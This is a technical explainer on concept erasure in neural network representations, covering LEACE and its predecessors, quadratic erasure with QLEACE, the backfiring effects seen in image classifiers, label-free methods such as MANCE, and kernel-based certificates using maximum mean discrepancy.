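$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \delta = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Only the first coordinate differs between the classes on average. We have Σ⁻¹δ = (4/3, −2/3) and δᵀΣ⁻¹δ = 8/3, so for centred vectors the fraction in the formula is x₁/2 − x₂/4. Multiplying by δ gives (x₁ − x₂/2, 0), and subtracting this from the vector gives

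$$r(x_1, x_2) = (x_2/2,\; x_2).$$

The second coordinate is unchanged. The first becomes x₂/2, its best linear prediction from the second. The coefficient is 1/2 because the covariance of the two coordinates is 1 and the variance of x₂ is 2. The class means move from (1, 0) and (−1, 0) to (0, 0). The mean squared edit is the variance of x₁ − x₂/2, which is 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Setting the first coordinate to zero, which is the orthogonal projection, also guards the concept, but its mean squared edit is the variance of x₁, which is 2.

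If every example's label is available when the edit is made, the edit can be smaller still. The appendix to *LEACE* derives this "oracle" version, and EleutherAI, the research group behind the method, also describes it on its blog. It subtracts from X its best linear prediction given Z. For a binary concept, this shifts each class so that its mean equals the overall mean. In the example, every vector moves one unit along the first axis, for an edit of 1. The ordinary version needs labels only for the fitting sample.

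### Why the projection is oblique

Applying LEACE twice has the same effect as applying it once, so it is a projection. In the example, it moves points horizontally onto the line x₁ = x₂/2. The projection is *oblique* because this movement is not perpendicular to the line. Earlier work used orthogonal projections because they give the nearest point on a chosen line or plane. But the condition PΣ_XZ = 0 determines only which directions P must remove, not where the projected points should lie. LEACE uses this freedom to reconstruct as much as it can of what it removes. The orthogonal projection is just as good only in special cases, such as when Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix.

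LEACE also makes the smallest mean-square edit of any affine eraser under every norm that comes from an inner product. For any fixed weight vector *u*, u·r(X) is the closest to u·X in mean square among all affine functions of X that are uncorrelated with Z, by the same argument that gave the closest row of D. A norm that comes from an inner product has the form ‖v‖² = vᵀMv, which in suitable axes is a weighted sum of squared readouts u·v with nonnegative weights. LEACE minimizes the mean of every term, so it minimizes the mean of the sum for every M. This includes Euclidean distance and Mahalanobis distance, which measures each change relative to the variance in its direction. If the vector then passes through a fixed linear layer, no other affine eraser that guards the concept changes the layer's output less in mean square.

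### Earlier methods

The earlier methods either approached linear guardedness by optimization or could reach it exactly but had no proof that they did. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). Each round trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, then uses an orthogonal projection to remove the direction of the classifier's weights. The rounds continue until no new classifier does better than guessing the most common class.

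One round is usually not enough, because a trained classifier's weights do not generally point along δ. In the example, the least-squares weights are proportional to (2, −1). Removing that direction leaves a mean difference of (0.4, 0.8), which a new probe can use. A second round removes this difference too, but leaves nothing of the two-dimensional representation. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) proves that INLP can remove more directions than necessary when the probe is a linear regression.

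"Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure" treats erasure as a game between two players. One picks a projection that removes a set number of directions, and the other picks the linear predictor that best predicts the label from the projected data. For linear regression, the paper derives the best projection in closed form, which removes the direction of the covariance between X and the label. It gives no closed form for logistic regression, so its method, R-LACE, enlarges the set of projections to a convex set and alternates gradient steps for the two players. The theorem on equal means later showed that, for centred data, the solution for linear regression is also optimal against logistic regression and every other convex loss.

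In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) remove δ directly with an orthogonal projection they call mean projection. On word embeddings (one fixed vector per word), this method needed one projection to keep linear probes from recovering gender, while INLP needed 10 to 15. INLP did better on some measures of gender bias, but adding random projections to mean projection produced the same improvements, so those gains seem to come from removing extra directions, whether or not those directions relate to gender.

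*Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022) introduces spectral attribute removal (SAL), which applies a singular value decomposition to Σ_XZ. This ranks the directions of X by how strongly they covary with the concept, and SAL projects out the top ones. The remaining covariance is exactly zero if SAL removes every direction with a nonzero singular value. For a binary concept and centred data, this is the same as mean projection. In a test on word embeddings, removing one direction left a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender unchanged, and removing two reduced it to 50.2%. One direction should have been enough, so the vectors were probably not centred, in which case the strongest direction would mostly reflect their common mean.

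None of these methods protects against nonlinear probes. After 35 rounds of INLP, a linear classifier distinguished male-associated from female-associated words with 49.3% accuracy, down from 100%, but a network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. *MANCE* (2026) therefore uses LEACE only as a first step and then removes directions in which the variance differs between classes.

### Gender in biographies

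In 2023, Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on short biographies labelled with the person's gender and profession. They ran each biography through BERT, a language model, took a vector from the last layer and erased gender from it. Logistic regression could then predict gender no better than chance. R-LACE came close with a similarly small edit, but INLP did not. LEACE was also about a hundred times faster.

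A profession classifier's accuracy fell from 79.3% on the original vectors to 77.3% on the erased ones. To measure bias, the researchers calculated the gap between the shares of women and men in each profession whom the classifier identified correctly. The root mean square of these gaps fell from 0.198 to 0.084, and the correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women fell from 0.867 to 0.392.

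Refitting the classifier to the erased vectors raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap again to 0.158. This is consistent with the theorem, because LEACE equalized the means of men and women over all the biographies together, whereas the gap compares men and women within each profession. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues had already warned that a classifier can still recover gender within a subgroup, such as nurses, even when it is guarded across the dataset as a whole.

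### Part of speech in language models

*Amnesic probing* tests whether a model uses a concept by removing the concept and watching how the model's behaviour changes. Its conclusions depend on the eraser. Belrose and colleagues erased 18 part-of-speech categories from BERT, one layer at a time. INLP removed 360 dimensions in 20 rounds, but a classifier could still predict part of speech better than by guessing the most common category. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. The effect on BERT's word predictions was largest at layer 6 with INLP, whereas with LEACE it was mild until layer 8 and largest at layer 11. If we trust LEACE, the more precise eraser, an analyst using INLP would have placed the model's use of part of speech several layers too early.

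*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) also favours precise erasers. In two of its three comparisons, random projections harmed the main task more than INLP did, so the harm from INLP could not be attributed to the erased property. This did not happen with mean projection or LEACE. These two methods gave very similar results, and the paper recommends starting with mean projection because it requires less computation.

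Belrose and colleagues then erased part of speech from every layer of larger language models, a procedure they call *concept scrubbing*. Editing one layer changes the vectors that reach later layers, so erasers fitted separately on the unedited model may fail when used together. Concept scrubbing therefore fits the eraser for the first layer, applies it, passes the edited vectors to the next layer, and repeats these steps through the last layer.

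They used about 4 million tokens (words or pieces of words) to fit the erasers and another 4 million to measure how well the models predicted text. As a control, they removed a random subspace with as many dimensions as the cross-covariance matrix spans. The table gives the loss in bits per byte of text. The last column is the loss from predicting each token using only its overall frequency.

| Model | No edit | Random subspace | LEACE | SAL | Frequency only |
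|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Random erasure did almost nothing, while LEACE more than doubled the loss of every model. Belrose and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on linearly encoded part of speech. They attribute the larger losses under SAL to collateral damage.

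LEACE probably caused collateral damage too. It left three of the four Pythia models worse than a predictor that uses only token frequencies, and a model that had lost only part-of-speech information should do better than that. The control matches the number of dimensions removed but not the size of the edit, and the directions that separate nouns from verbs may carry far more variance than random ones. The experiment therefore shows that these directions matter a great deal, but not how much of the loss comes from removing part-of-speech information itself.

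At some layers in early experiments, LEACE made the vectors grow until the computation failed. An oblique projection can lengthen a vector, as when the eraser in the two-dimensional example sends (0, 2) to (1, 2). But with exact covariances, LEACE cannot raise the total variance of the data it was fitted on, so the growth probably came from numerical error or unusual vectors. The remedy was to average the LEACE matrix with the orthogonal projection matrix, with weights chosen so that the total variance did not grow. The average still guards the concept exactly, because both matrices send Σ_XZ to zero.

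### Keeping information about a task

Erasing one concept can make another harder to predict. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, measure this by erasing the first concept with LEACE and recording how much of its advantage a probe loses on the second. In the two-dimensional example, suppose a task label *y* has variance 1 and covariance 1 with each coordinate. Before erasure, a linear regression explains 2/3 of the variance of *y*. After erasure, only x₂ is usable and the regression explains 1/2, so it loses a quarter of its advantage.

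Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a second condition to the LEACE problem. Their eraser, now known as SPLINCE, must satisfy

$$P\,\Sigma_{XZ} = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad P\,\Sigma_{Xy} = \Sigma_{Xy},$$

so that the covariance between the representation and the task label stays the same. Among the matrices that meet both conditions, SPLINCE has the smallest mean squared edit, and it also has a closed form. The two conditions conflict if the task and the concept covary with X in the same direction, because P cannot both remove that direction and keep it. In the example, SPLINCE sends (x₁, x₂) to (x₂, x₂), with an edit of 2.

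Preserving the covariance can still leave the label harder to predict. LEACE, SPLINCE and the orthogonal projection turn the vector into (x₂/2, x₂), (x₂, x₂) and (0, x₂), respectively. All three depend only on x₂, so a regression refitted to any of them explains half the variance of *y*. Holstege and colleagues prove more generally that if two projections remove the same directions and the loss has a unique minimum, a linear model refitted without a penalty on its weights makes the same predictions after either projection.

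The choice between LEACE and SPLINCE matters when the refitting includes a penalty or when the later layers stay frozen. Even then, SPLINCE is not always better. The best linear prediction of *y* from the original vector is (x₁ + x₂)/3. Applied to erased vectors without refitting, this formula has a mean squared error of 0.50 after LEACE and 0.56 after SPLINCE. No affine eraser that guards the concept can do better than LEACE here, because LEACE changes every fixed linear readout as little as possible. Any advantage of SPLINCE must come from another loss, a penalty, a different readout or a change in the population.

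In experiments with biographies, Holstege and colleagues built training sets in which being a professor was correlated with being male to varying degrees, and a test set in which the two were uncorrelated. They then erased gender and refitted a classifier with a penalty. As the training correlation grew stronger, SPLINCE was more accurate than LEACE and SAL, both overall and on the combination of profession and gender with the lowest accuracy.

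Holstege and colleagues also edited the last layer of frozen Llama models and measured how strongly two scores for a profession word affected the odds of "he" over "she" as the next word. One score measures stereotype, as with "plumber", and the other measures factual gender, as with "waitress". In Llama 2 7B, a one-unit rise in the stereotype score multiplied the odds by 3.59 before editing, 0.85 after LEACE and 0.79 after SPLINCE, so both erasers slightly reversed the effect. The factor for factual gender fell from 15.7 to 12.1 with LEACE but rose to 24.3 with SPLINCE, which made the model rely on factual gender more than before. In Llama 3 8B, the same factor fell from 19.0 to 7.7 with LEACE and to 13.4 with SPLINCE. They note that SPLINCE can distort the vectors, because it prioritizes preserving the covariance over keeping the edit small, and that it sometimes fails in middle layers.

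### Steering as erasure

Developers often control a generative model by *steering*, which means changing its internal vectors along a chosen direction while it produces output. To suppress a concept, they typically subtract each vector's component along the difference in means. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that this edit is the same as LEACE when the vectors have mean zero and identity covariance. Without those assumptions, the edit still guards a binary concept exactly because it removes δ, but it is generally larger than necessary, as with the orthogonal projection in the two-dimensional example.

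Subtracting twice the component reverses the covariance with the concept. Gaintseva and colleagues used this to make an image generator draw motorcycles when asked for horses. They also compared plain steering with a version that whitens as LEACE does, measuring side effects by a standard distance between the original and steered sets of images for unrelated prompts. Whitening reduced this distance from 42.7 to 25.2 for cows, from 18.9 to 12.6 for pigs and from 28.6 to 20.8 for dogs, but raised it from 24.6 to 28.2 for legislators.

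Steering tools usually let the user adjust the strength β, the multiple of the component that they subtract. This scales the covariance with the concept by 1 − β, so the covariance is zero only at β = 1. At any other strength, even β = 0.99, the edit is invertible, so an affine probe whose weights can be arbitrarily large can undo it, and the usable information is unchanged.

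## Can exact erasure be extended to quadratic probes?

Exact erasure extends to quadratic probes, but the known method needs the label of every vector it edits. In some experiments, neural networks also learned the concept more easily from the edited data than from the original.

A quadratic probe can use squares and products of coordinates as well as the coordinates themselves. With two coordinates, its score for a class is

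$$b + w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + a_{11}x_1^2 + a_{12}x_1x_2 + a_{22}x_2^2.$$

A polynomial probe of degree N can use products of up to N coordinates, with repeats. The average of such a product is called a *moment*, and its order is the number of factors. Quirke and Belrose proved that probes of degree N cannot recover the concept if and only if every moment up to order N is the same in every class.

For quadratic probes, this means E[X | Z = j] and E[XXᵀ | Z = j] must be the same for every class *j*. A class's covariance matrix is its E[XXᵀ] minus the outer product of its mean with itself, so the condition is equivalent to all classes having the same mean and the same covariance matrix.

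### The linear proof, applied to products

A polynomial probe of degree N is an affine function of φ(x), the vector of all products of up to N coordinates of x, so the proof for affine probes applies with φ(X) in place of X. If the class averages of φ(X) are equal, Jensen's inequality shows that no such probe beats the best constant predictor. If the average of some product differs between classes, a small weight of the right sign on that product lowers the log loss. The theorem has the same scope as the linear one and also requires finite moments.

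The four points in the plane meet the condition for affine probes but not for quadratic ones. Both classes have mean zero, and their covariance matrices are

$$\Sigma_{+} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_{-} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

They differ only in the average of x₁x₂, which is the product that the successful probe used.

The number of conditions grows quickly with the degree. A vector of 768 coordinates, the size BERT produces, has 768 first-order moments, 296,064 moments up to order two, and about 76 million up to order three.

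A quadratic probe is affine in φ(x), and applying LEACE to φ(X) makes the class averages equal, but the result is usually not the list of products of any real vector. For the four points, LEACE would set the entry for x₁x₂ to zero while leaving x₁ and x₂ at ±1, and no real vector has those entries. Kernel methods, the subject of the next section, work with the products themselves. But if another part of the network has to read the edited vector, the eraser must change X, which also changes every product.

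### Moving each class to a shared mean and covariance

Quirke and Belrose derive QLEACE (quadratic LEACE), an eraser that applies a different map to each class. Let class *j* have probability p_j, mean m_j, covariance matrix Σ_j and map T_j. After the edit, every class must have the same mean *m* and the same covariance matrix S. The theorem does not specify *m* and S, so Quirke and Belrose choose them and the maps to minimize the mean squared edit.

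This is a problem in *optimal transport*, the study of the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. Suppose first that *m* and S are fixed. The mean squared edit for class *j* is

$$\|m_j - m\|^2 + \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_j + \mathrm{tr}\,S - 2\,\mathrm{tr}\,C_j,$$

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and C_j is the covariance, within the class, between the original vector and the edited one. Only C_j depends on the map, so the best map keeps the edited vector as correlated as possible with the original. That map is affine:

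$$T_j(x) = m + A_j(x - m_j), \qquad A_j = \Sigma_j^{-1/2}\big(\Sigma_j^{1/2} S\, \Sigma_j^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Sigma_j^{-1/2}.$$

Multiplying out A_jΣ_jA_j gives S, so the transformed class has the right covariance. The map is best whatever the shape of the distribution, because Gaussian pairs have the lowest transport cost among all pairs of distributions with given means and covariances, and the affine map achieves that cost for any distribution with the same mean and covariance.

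It remains to choose the targets. The best *m* is the overall mean. The best S, called the *barycentre* of the class covariances, solves

$$S = \sum_j p_j \big(S^{1/2}\,\Sigma_j\, S^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}.$$

This equation means that if we map a point from the shared distribution back to each class, the average of the resulting points, weighted by the class probabilities, is the original point. Otherwise, moving the shared distribution towards these averages would make the total edit smaller.

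When all the covariance matrices have the same principal axes, the shared standard deviation along each axis is the weighted average of the class standard deviations. Otherwise S has no simple formula, and Quirke and Belrose find it with an iterative algorithm. Given S, the maps have a closed form. If the classes already have equal covariances, every A_j is the identity and QLEACE only shifts the means, as the oracle version of LEACE does.

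The derivation assumes that every class covariance matrix has full rank, meaning that the class varies in every direction. The four points violate this assumption because each class lies on a line. The barycentre equation still has the solution S = ½I, but no affine map can give a class this covariance, because that would require spreading a line over a plane. The assumption also fails for sample covariances when a class has no more examples than the vectors have coordinates.

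### Two classes with different spreads

In the earlier example, two equally likely normal classes have mean 0 and standard deviations 1 and 3, so affine probes have no difference in means to use. A quadratic probe can exactly match the true log-odds of the wider class, 4x²/9 − ln 3. The matching probe predicts the wider class when |x| exceeds about 1.57 and is right 74% of the time.

If the shared standard deviation is *s*, the barycentre equation becomes

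$$s^2 = \tfrac12 (s \cdot 1) + \tfrac12 (s \cdot 3) = 2s,$$

so *s* = 2. The narrow class moves by x ↦ 2x and the wide class by x ↦ 2x/3. Each factor is the target standard deviation divided by the original one, a special case of the map that *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) also gives. The narrow class's edit is *x*, with mean square 1, and the wide class's is −x/3, with mean square 9/9 = 1. The mean squared edit is therefore 1.

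Moving both classes to a midpoint requires a smaller mean squared edit than moving one class all the way to the other. *Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) uses the same transport map but leaves one class unchanged. In the example, the other class would have to change its standard deviation by 2 instead of 1, and the mean squared edit would be 2.

After QLEACE, both classes are Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, so no probe of any kind can tell them apart. The same holds in any number of dimensions if every class is Gaussian, because an affine map of a Gaussian is Gaussian and a Gaussian is determined by its mean and covariance. For other distributions, third and higher moments can still differ between the classes.

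The example also shows why QLEACE uses a separate map for each class. A single affine map x ↦ ax + b would give the classes standard deviations of |a| and 3|a|. These are equal only if *a* = 0, which sends every point to the same value, with a mean squared edit of at least 5. A single nonlinear map that sends every positive *x* to 1.6 and every negative *x* to −1.6 does better. It gives both classes the same distribution, with a mean squared edit of about 2.45. But this works only because both classes are symmetric about zero, and it discards everything about *x* except its sign.

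### How the edit can add information

We must know each vector's class to choose the map that QLEACE applies to it. We know the classes in a fully labelled dataset, but not for new, unlabelled inputs.

The more serious problem is that the edited vector now depends on the label Z directly, not only through X. By the data-processing inequality, no processing of X alone can raise its mutual information with Z, which is why EleutherAI describes ordinary LEACE as safe to use in any context. The inequality does not apply to an eraser that also takes Z as input.

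A small change to the example shows the effect. Keep the standard deviations at 1 and 3, but let X take only a few values:

| Class | X before the edit | Map | X after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0 with probability 8/9, otherwise 3 or −3 | 2x | 0 with probability 8/9, otherwise 6 or −6 |
| Wide | 3 or −3 | 2x/3 | 2 or −2 |

The two signs are equally likely in both classes. Before the edit, a value of 3 or −3 could come from either class, and the mutual information was 0.74 bits, all of which a quadratic probe could extract. After the edit, both classes have mean 0 and variance 4, so quadratic probes can extract nothing. But the classes no longer share any values, so the mutual information has risen to the full 1 bit. A probe of degree four can use this information. The average of X⁴ is 144 in one class and 16 in the other, and a degree-four polynomial in *x* can be positive at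 ±2 and negative at 0 and ±6.

The certificate for quadratic probes remains correct throughout. For anyone with a richer probe, though, the eraser has made the concept easier to recover.

Pixel values lie between fixed limits, so the set of possible images is a box with one dimension for each pixel value. Quirke and Belrose point out that QLEACE slants and stretches this box differently for each class. A sufficiently expressive network may learn to recognize which class's box an image came from.

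Missing labels can be predicted. Singh and colleagues did this for biographies, using a network with one hidden layer that predicted gender with 96.8% accuracy. They transformed the vectors it classified as male to match the mean and covariance of the female ones. Because this edit depends only on X, it cannot add information. But the classes' means and covariances no longer match exactly, because the network misclassifies some vectors.

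Even so, matching means and covariances reduced bias more than linear erasure did. For a profession classifier trained on BERT vectors, the root mean square gap between men and women was 0.155 without an edit, 0.137 after LEACE and 0.093 after matching. Matching lowered accuracy from 79.9% to 78.5%. Results for GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B followed the same pattern.

If the classes' means and covariances match, the expected squared distance between two random vectors is the same whether or not they share a class, because it depends only on those moments. Vectors from the same class could still cluster locally. Singh and colleagues also looked at nearest neighbours, and found that after the edit about 52% of a vector's 128 nearest neighbours shared its gender label, the share expected by chance.

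### Image classifiers trained on erased data

Quirke and Belrose developed QLEACE to study how neural networks learn. Earlier work suggested that networks learn simple statistics, such as class means and covariances, before more complex ones. If so, removing the simple statistics should slow learning. To test this, Quirke and Belrose treated each image as the vector X and its category as the concept Z, then trained classifiers on the edited images.

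They used three image datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFARNet and Street View House Numbers (SVHN). To measure how hard a dataset is to learn, they computed its *prequential description length*, the area under a curve that plots validation log loss against the number of training examples. This length is greater when a network needs more examples to reach a low loss. They averaged the results over five random seeds.

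The experiments included two approximate quadratic erasers. ALF-QLEACE (approximate label-free QLEACE) first applies LEACE and then removes directions in which the class covariances differ most. The gradient-based method adjusts the images themselves by numerical optimization, without a formula for an eraser. It penalizes differences between class means, differences between class covariances, and distance from the original images.

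The table gives description lengths for CIFAR-10 with each pixel value rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1. The MLP is a fully connected network, LeNet and ConvNeXt V2 are a small and a modern convolutional network, respectively, and Swin V2 is an image transformer.

| Network | No edit | LEACE | ALF-QLEACE | Gradient-based | QLEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 7.14 | 8.49 | 8.94 | 10.02 | 11.41 |
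| LeNet | 5.62 | 6.59 | 6.83 | 8.71 | 8.68 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.09 | 5.20 | 4.92 | 5.37 | 1.67 |
| Swin V2 | 8.18 | 9.00 | 8.67 | 9.29 | 9.08 |

Consistent with the theory, LEACE made learning harder for the MLP and LeNet, and QLEACE made it harder still. But ConvNeXt learned far more easily from the QLEACE images than from the originals, an effect Quirke and Belrose call *backfiring*.

On CIFAR-10, ConvNeXt and Swin at first learned more slowly from images edited with QLEACE than from any others. After about 16 passes through the data, the loss dropped sharply and ended below the loss on unedited images. Swin's description length was still higher than on unedited images, because the measure also includes the slow start. Someone who tested these networks after ten passes would have concluded that the erasure worked.

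On CIFARNet, erasure backfired for MLPs with two or three layers as well as for modern architectures. Quirke and Belrose do not report backfiring on SVHN. EleutherAI had already seen the effect in preliminary experiments with the oracle version of LEACE, which also takes the label as input.

The networks improved on validation images. Those images were presumably edited with the QLEACE maps for their own classes, since otherwise they would not carry the added signal. The danger is therefore greatest when someone releases an edited dataset and others train new networks on it. EleutherAI suggests using the oracle eraser on the internal vectors of a frozen model, which cannot adapt to the traces the edit leaves.

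The gradient-based method did not backfire in these experiments. But each image's edit depends on its class, so the data-processing inequality does not rule out added information. In several feedforward networks, the method slowed learning much less than QLEACE did, so it may have left some quadratic information in place. It also produces only an edited dataset, with no eraser for new images.

In most runs without rescaled pixels, ALF-QLEACE slowed learning less than LEACE alone, even though it applies LEACE first and then removes more. The extra removal cannot have added information about the class. Quirke and Belrose suspected that removing directions of very high variance made the remaining data easier to train on, but rescaling the pixels gave ambiguous evidence. LEACE slowed learning consistently, but they conclude that the known quadratic erasers are unreliable and recommend caution.

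### Erasers that do not need the label

A single affine map can sometimes match the covariances of two classes without destroying everything. Let D be the difference between the two covariance matrices, and let P be the eraser's matrix. The covariances match after the edit exactly when

$$P D P^\top = 0.$$

The eraser can keep at most as many dimensions as D has zero eigenvalues, plus the smaller of its counts of positive and negative eigenvalues. If D has no zero eigenvalues, the eraser has to remove at least half of the dimensions. If one class is more spread out in every direction, as in the one-dimensional example, it can keep none. By comparison, LEACE removes one dimension for a binary concept.

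Label-free methods therefore only make the class covariances more alike. Quirke and Belrose compare each class covariance with the average over classes. At each step, ALF-QLEACE finds the direction in which some class differs most from that average, projects it out, and recomputes the covariances. The initial LEACE step makes the class means equal, and they stay equal because each projection applies the same linear map to every vector. Erasure therefore remains exact for affine probes, but not for quadratic ones.

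Each step of ALF-QLEACE is not always the best way to remove one direction, though Quirke and Belrose describe it that way. Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have variances 2 and 1 in one class and 1 and 2 in the other. ALF-QLEACE would remove one coordinate and leave the other, whose variance still differs between the classes. Keeping only their sum also removes one direction, and the sum has variance 3 in both classes.

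*MANCE* includes a similar step for binary concepts. After LEACE, it finds the two eigenvectors of D with the largest absolute eigenvalues and projects them out. This takes seconds and avoids the full-rank assumption, which would fail for the largest vectors in the experiments. Those vectors had 5,376 coordinates, and with 7,200 training examples in total, at least one class had too few examples for a full-rank sample covariance.

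Removing two directions equalizes the covariances only if D has no other eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues. The paper treats the remaining eigenvectors as noise and found that removing more of them did not reduce what a probe could recover. But a newly trained network with one hidden layer still beat always guessing the more common class by 14.8 percentage points when predicting gender, and by 11.5 points when predicting whether a response was safe. This remaining signal could come from smaller differences in covariance, from higher moments, or from both. Like ALF-QLEACE, the covariance step keeps the exact linear guarantee but not the quadratic one.

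The main part of MANCE then goes after whatever a nonlinear probe can still find. Its name stands for manifold-aware concept erasure, and it assumes that natural representations lie near a curved surface of fewer dimensions, called a *manifold*. Each of its 60 rounds works as follows:

1. Use a neural network trained to predict the concept, retraining it every eight rounds.
2. For each vector, compute the direction in which the network's prediction changes fastest.
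3. Find the vector's nearest neighbours among the unedited representations, and use them to estimate the directions in which natural vectors vary.
4. Keep only the part of the prediction's direction that lies along these natural directions.
5. Reduce the vector's component along the result, moving it at most a tenth of the average distance to those neighbours.

The experiments covered 13 language models and three concepts (gender, safety and sycophancy), giving 39 combinations. For each method, the comparison included only edits that lowered accuracy on a related task, such as predicting profession, by at most 3 points. After these edits, a new probe beat the majority guess by an average of 18.6 points with LEACE, 8.9 with LEACE and the covariance step, and 0.0 with the full method. The full method met the 3-point limit in 37 of the 39 combinations and reached chance in 32. Without the restriction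 to natural directions, the average was 9.8 points and only 30 combinations met the limit.

These are strong results against the probe used, but they do not bound what other probes could do. *MANCE* presents them as measurements under a fixed procedure, not guarantees. The test probe had 128 hidden units and trained for only 200 steps. For each method, the researchers also chose the round with test accuracy closest to chance, which makes the reported leakage look smaller. With 2,400 test examples, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about one point, so this selection can hide a small remaining signal.

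The full method also loses the exact guarantee for affine probes. It begins with LEACE, but the later rounds move each vector differently and can make the class means differ again. Applying LEACE once more at the end would make them equal on the fitting sample.

Other label-free methods try to match the whole distribution of each class. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) looks for an orthogonal projection that makes the class distributions as similar as possible, a stronger aim than matching means and covariances. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train an encoder to produce the edited vector from X alone and a decoder to reconstruct X from the edited vector and the label. They prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and the edited vector is independent of the concept in the population, no probe can recover the concept. Under the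 same conditions, no other deterministic function of X that is independent of the concept retains more information about X. The theorem assumes independence, which training on a finite sample does not guarantee.

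## What can be certified against kernel probes?

A kernel probe is an affine probe on a fixed list of nonlinear features of X, so the equal-means theorem applies to it with those features in place of the coordinates. For the most widely used kernels, though, the list is rich enough that equal means imply the representation is independent of the concept. An exact certificate against these probes therefore also covers every other probe.

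A *kernel* is a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two vectors are and equals an inner product of their features:

$$k(x, y) = \langle \phi(x), \phi(y) \rangle .$$

For vectors with two coordinates, the quadratic kernel (x·y + 1)² corresponds to six features: a constant, the two coordinates, their squares and their product, each multiplied by a fixed number. The Gaussian kernel exp(−γ‖x − y‖²) corresponds to infinitely many, and its parameter γ sets how fast similarity falls with distance. A kernel probe computes the score

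$$s(x) = b + \langle w, \phi(x) \rangle ,$$

with a separate *b* and *w* for each class if there are more than two. Nobody has to write out the features, because training yields a score of the form b + Σ cᵢ k(xᵢ, x), a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples.

### Equal means in feature space

Let μ_j = E[φ(X) | Z = j] be the average feature vector in class *j*. It exists if E[√k(X, X)] is finite, which is always true for the Gaussian kernel because k(x, x) = 1. A probe's average score in class *j* is b + ⟨w, μ_j⟩, so the proof for polynomial probes also works here. If all the μ_j are equal, no kernel probe beats the best constant under any convex loss, but if two of them differ, some kernel probe beats it under log loss.

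For two classes, the distance between the average feature vectors is the *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define it as the largest difference between the two class averages that any function with weights of length at most 1 can produce, and prove that the two descriptions agree:

$$\mathrm{MMD} = \max_{\|w\| \le 1} \langle w,\, \mu_1 - \mu_0 \rangle = \|\mu_1 - \mu_0\| .$$

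The function that attains the maximum is called the *witness function*. Its value at a point is proportional to the point's average similarity to class 1 minus its average similarity to class 0. Expanding the square gives a formula that uses only the kernel:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(X_1, X_1') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(X_1, X_0) + \mathbb{E}\,k(X_0, X_0'),$$

where X₁ and X₁′ are independent draws from class 1, and X₀ and X₀′ are independent draws from class 0.

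The four points in the plane show how much depends on the kernel. With the linear kernel x·y, all three averages are zero, so the MMD is zero and affine probes learn nothing. With a Gaussian kernel, two draws from the same class are either the same corner, with similarity 1, or opposite corners, with similarity e^(−8γ). Draws from different classes are always neighbouring corners, with similarity e^(−4γ). So

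$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = 1 + e^{-8\gamma} - 2e^{-4\gamma} = \big(1 - e^{-4\gamma}\big)^2,$$

which is positive for every γ above zero.

### When equal means force independence

A kernel is *characteristic* if two distributions with the same average feature vector must be identical. The quadratic kernel is not characteristic, since it cannot distinguish distributions that have the same mean and variance but different kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are).

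Gretton and colleagues illustrate the difference with a normal distribution and a Laplace distribution that have the same mean and variance. The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails. If these were the two classes of a concept, quadratic probes would gain nothing and QLEACE would leave the data unchanged. With a Gaussian kernel and 20,000 samples, the estimated witness function is negative at the centre and in the tails, where the Laplace density is higher, and positive in between.

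If two classes have distributions on a closed and bounded region, their MMD under a Gaussian kernel is zero only if the distributions are identical. The kernel is *universal* on such a region, meaning that its functions can approximate any continuous function to within any error ε > 0. If the MMD is zero, each of the kernel's functions has the same average in both classes, so the averages of any continuous function differ by at most 2ε. Since ε can be as small as we like, these averages are equal, and two distributions that give every continuous function the same average are identical.

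The Gaussian kernel is also characteristic on all of *d*-dimensional space, and so is the Laplace kernel, exp(−γ‖x − y‖₁). More generally, *Hilbert space embeddings and metrics on probability measures* (2009) proves that a bounded continuous kernel that depends only on x − y is characteristic exactly when the support of its Fourier transform is the whole space. Loosely, the kernel must respond to differences between distributions at every frequency. The kernel cos(x − y) on the line responds to only one frequency, so it is not characteristic. Its two features are cos x and sin x, and many different distributions have the same averages of both.

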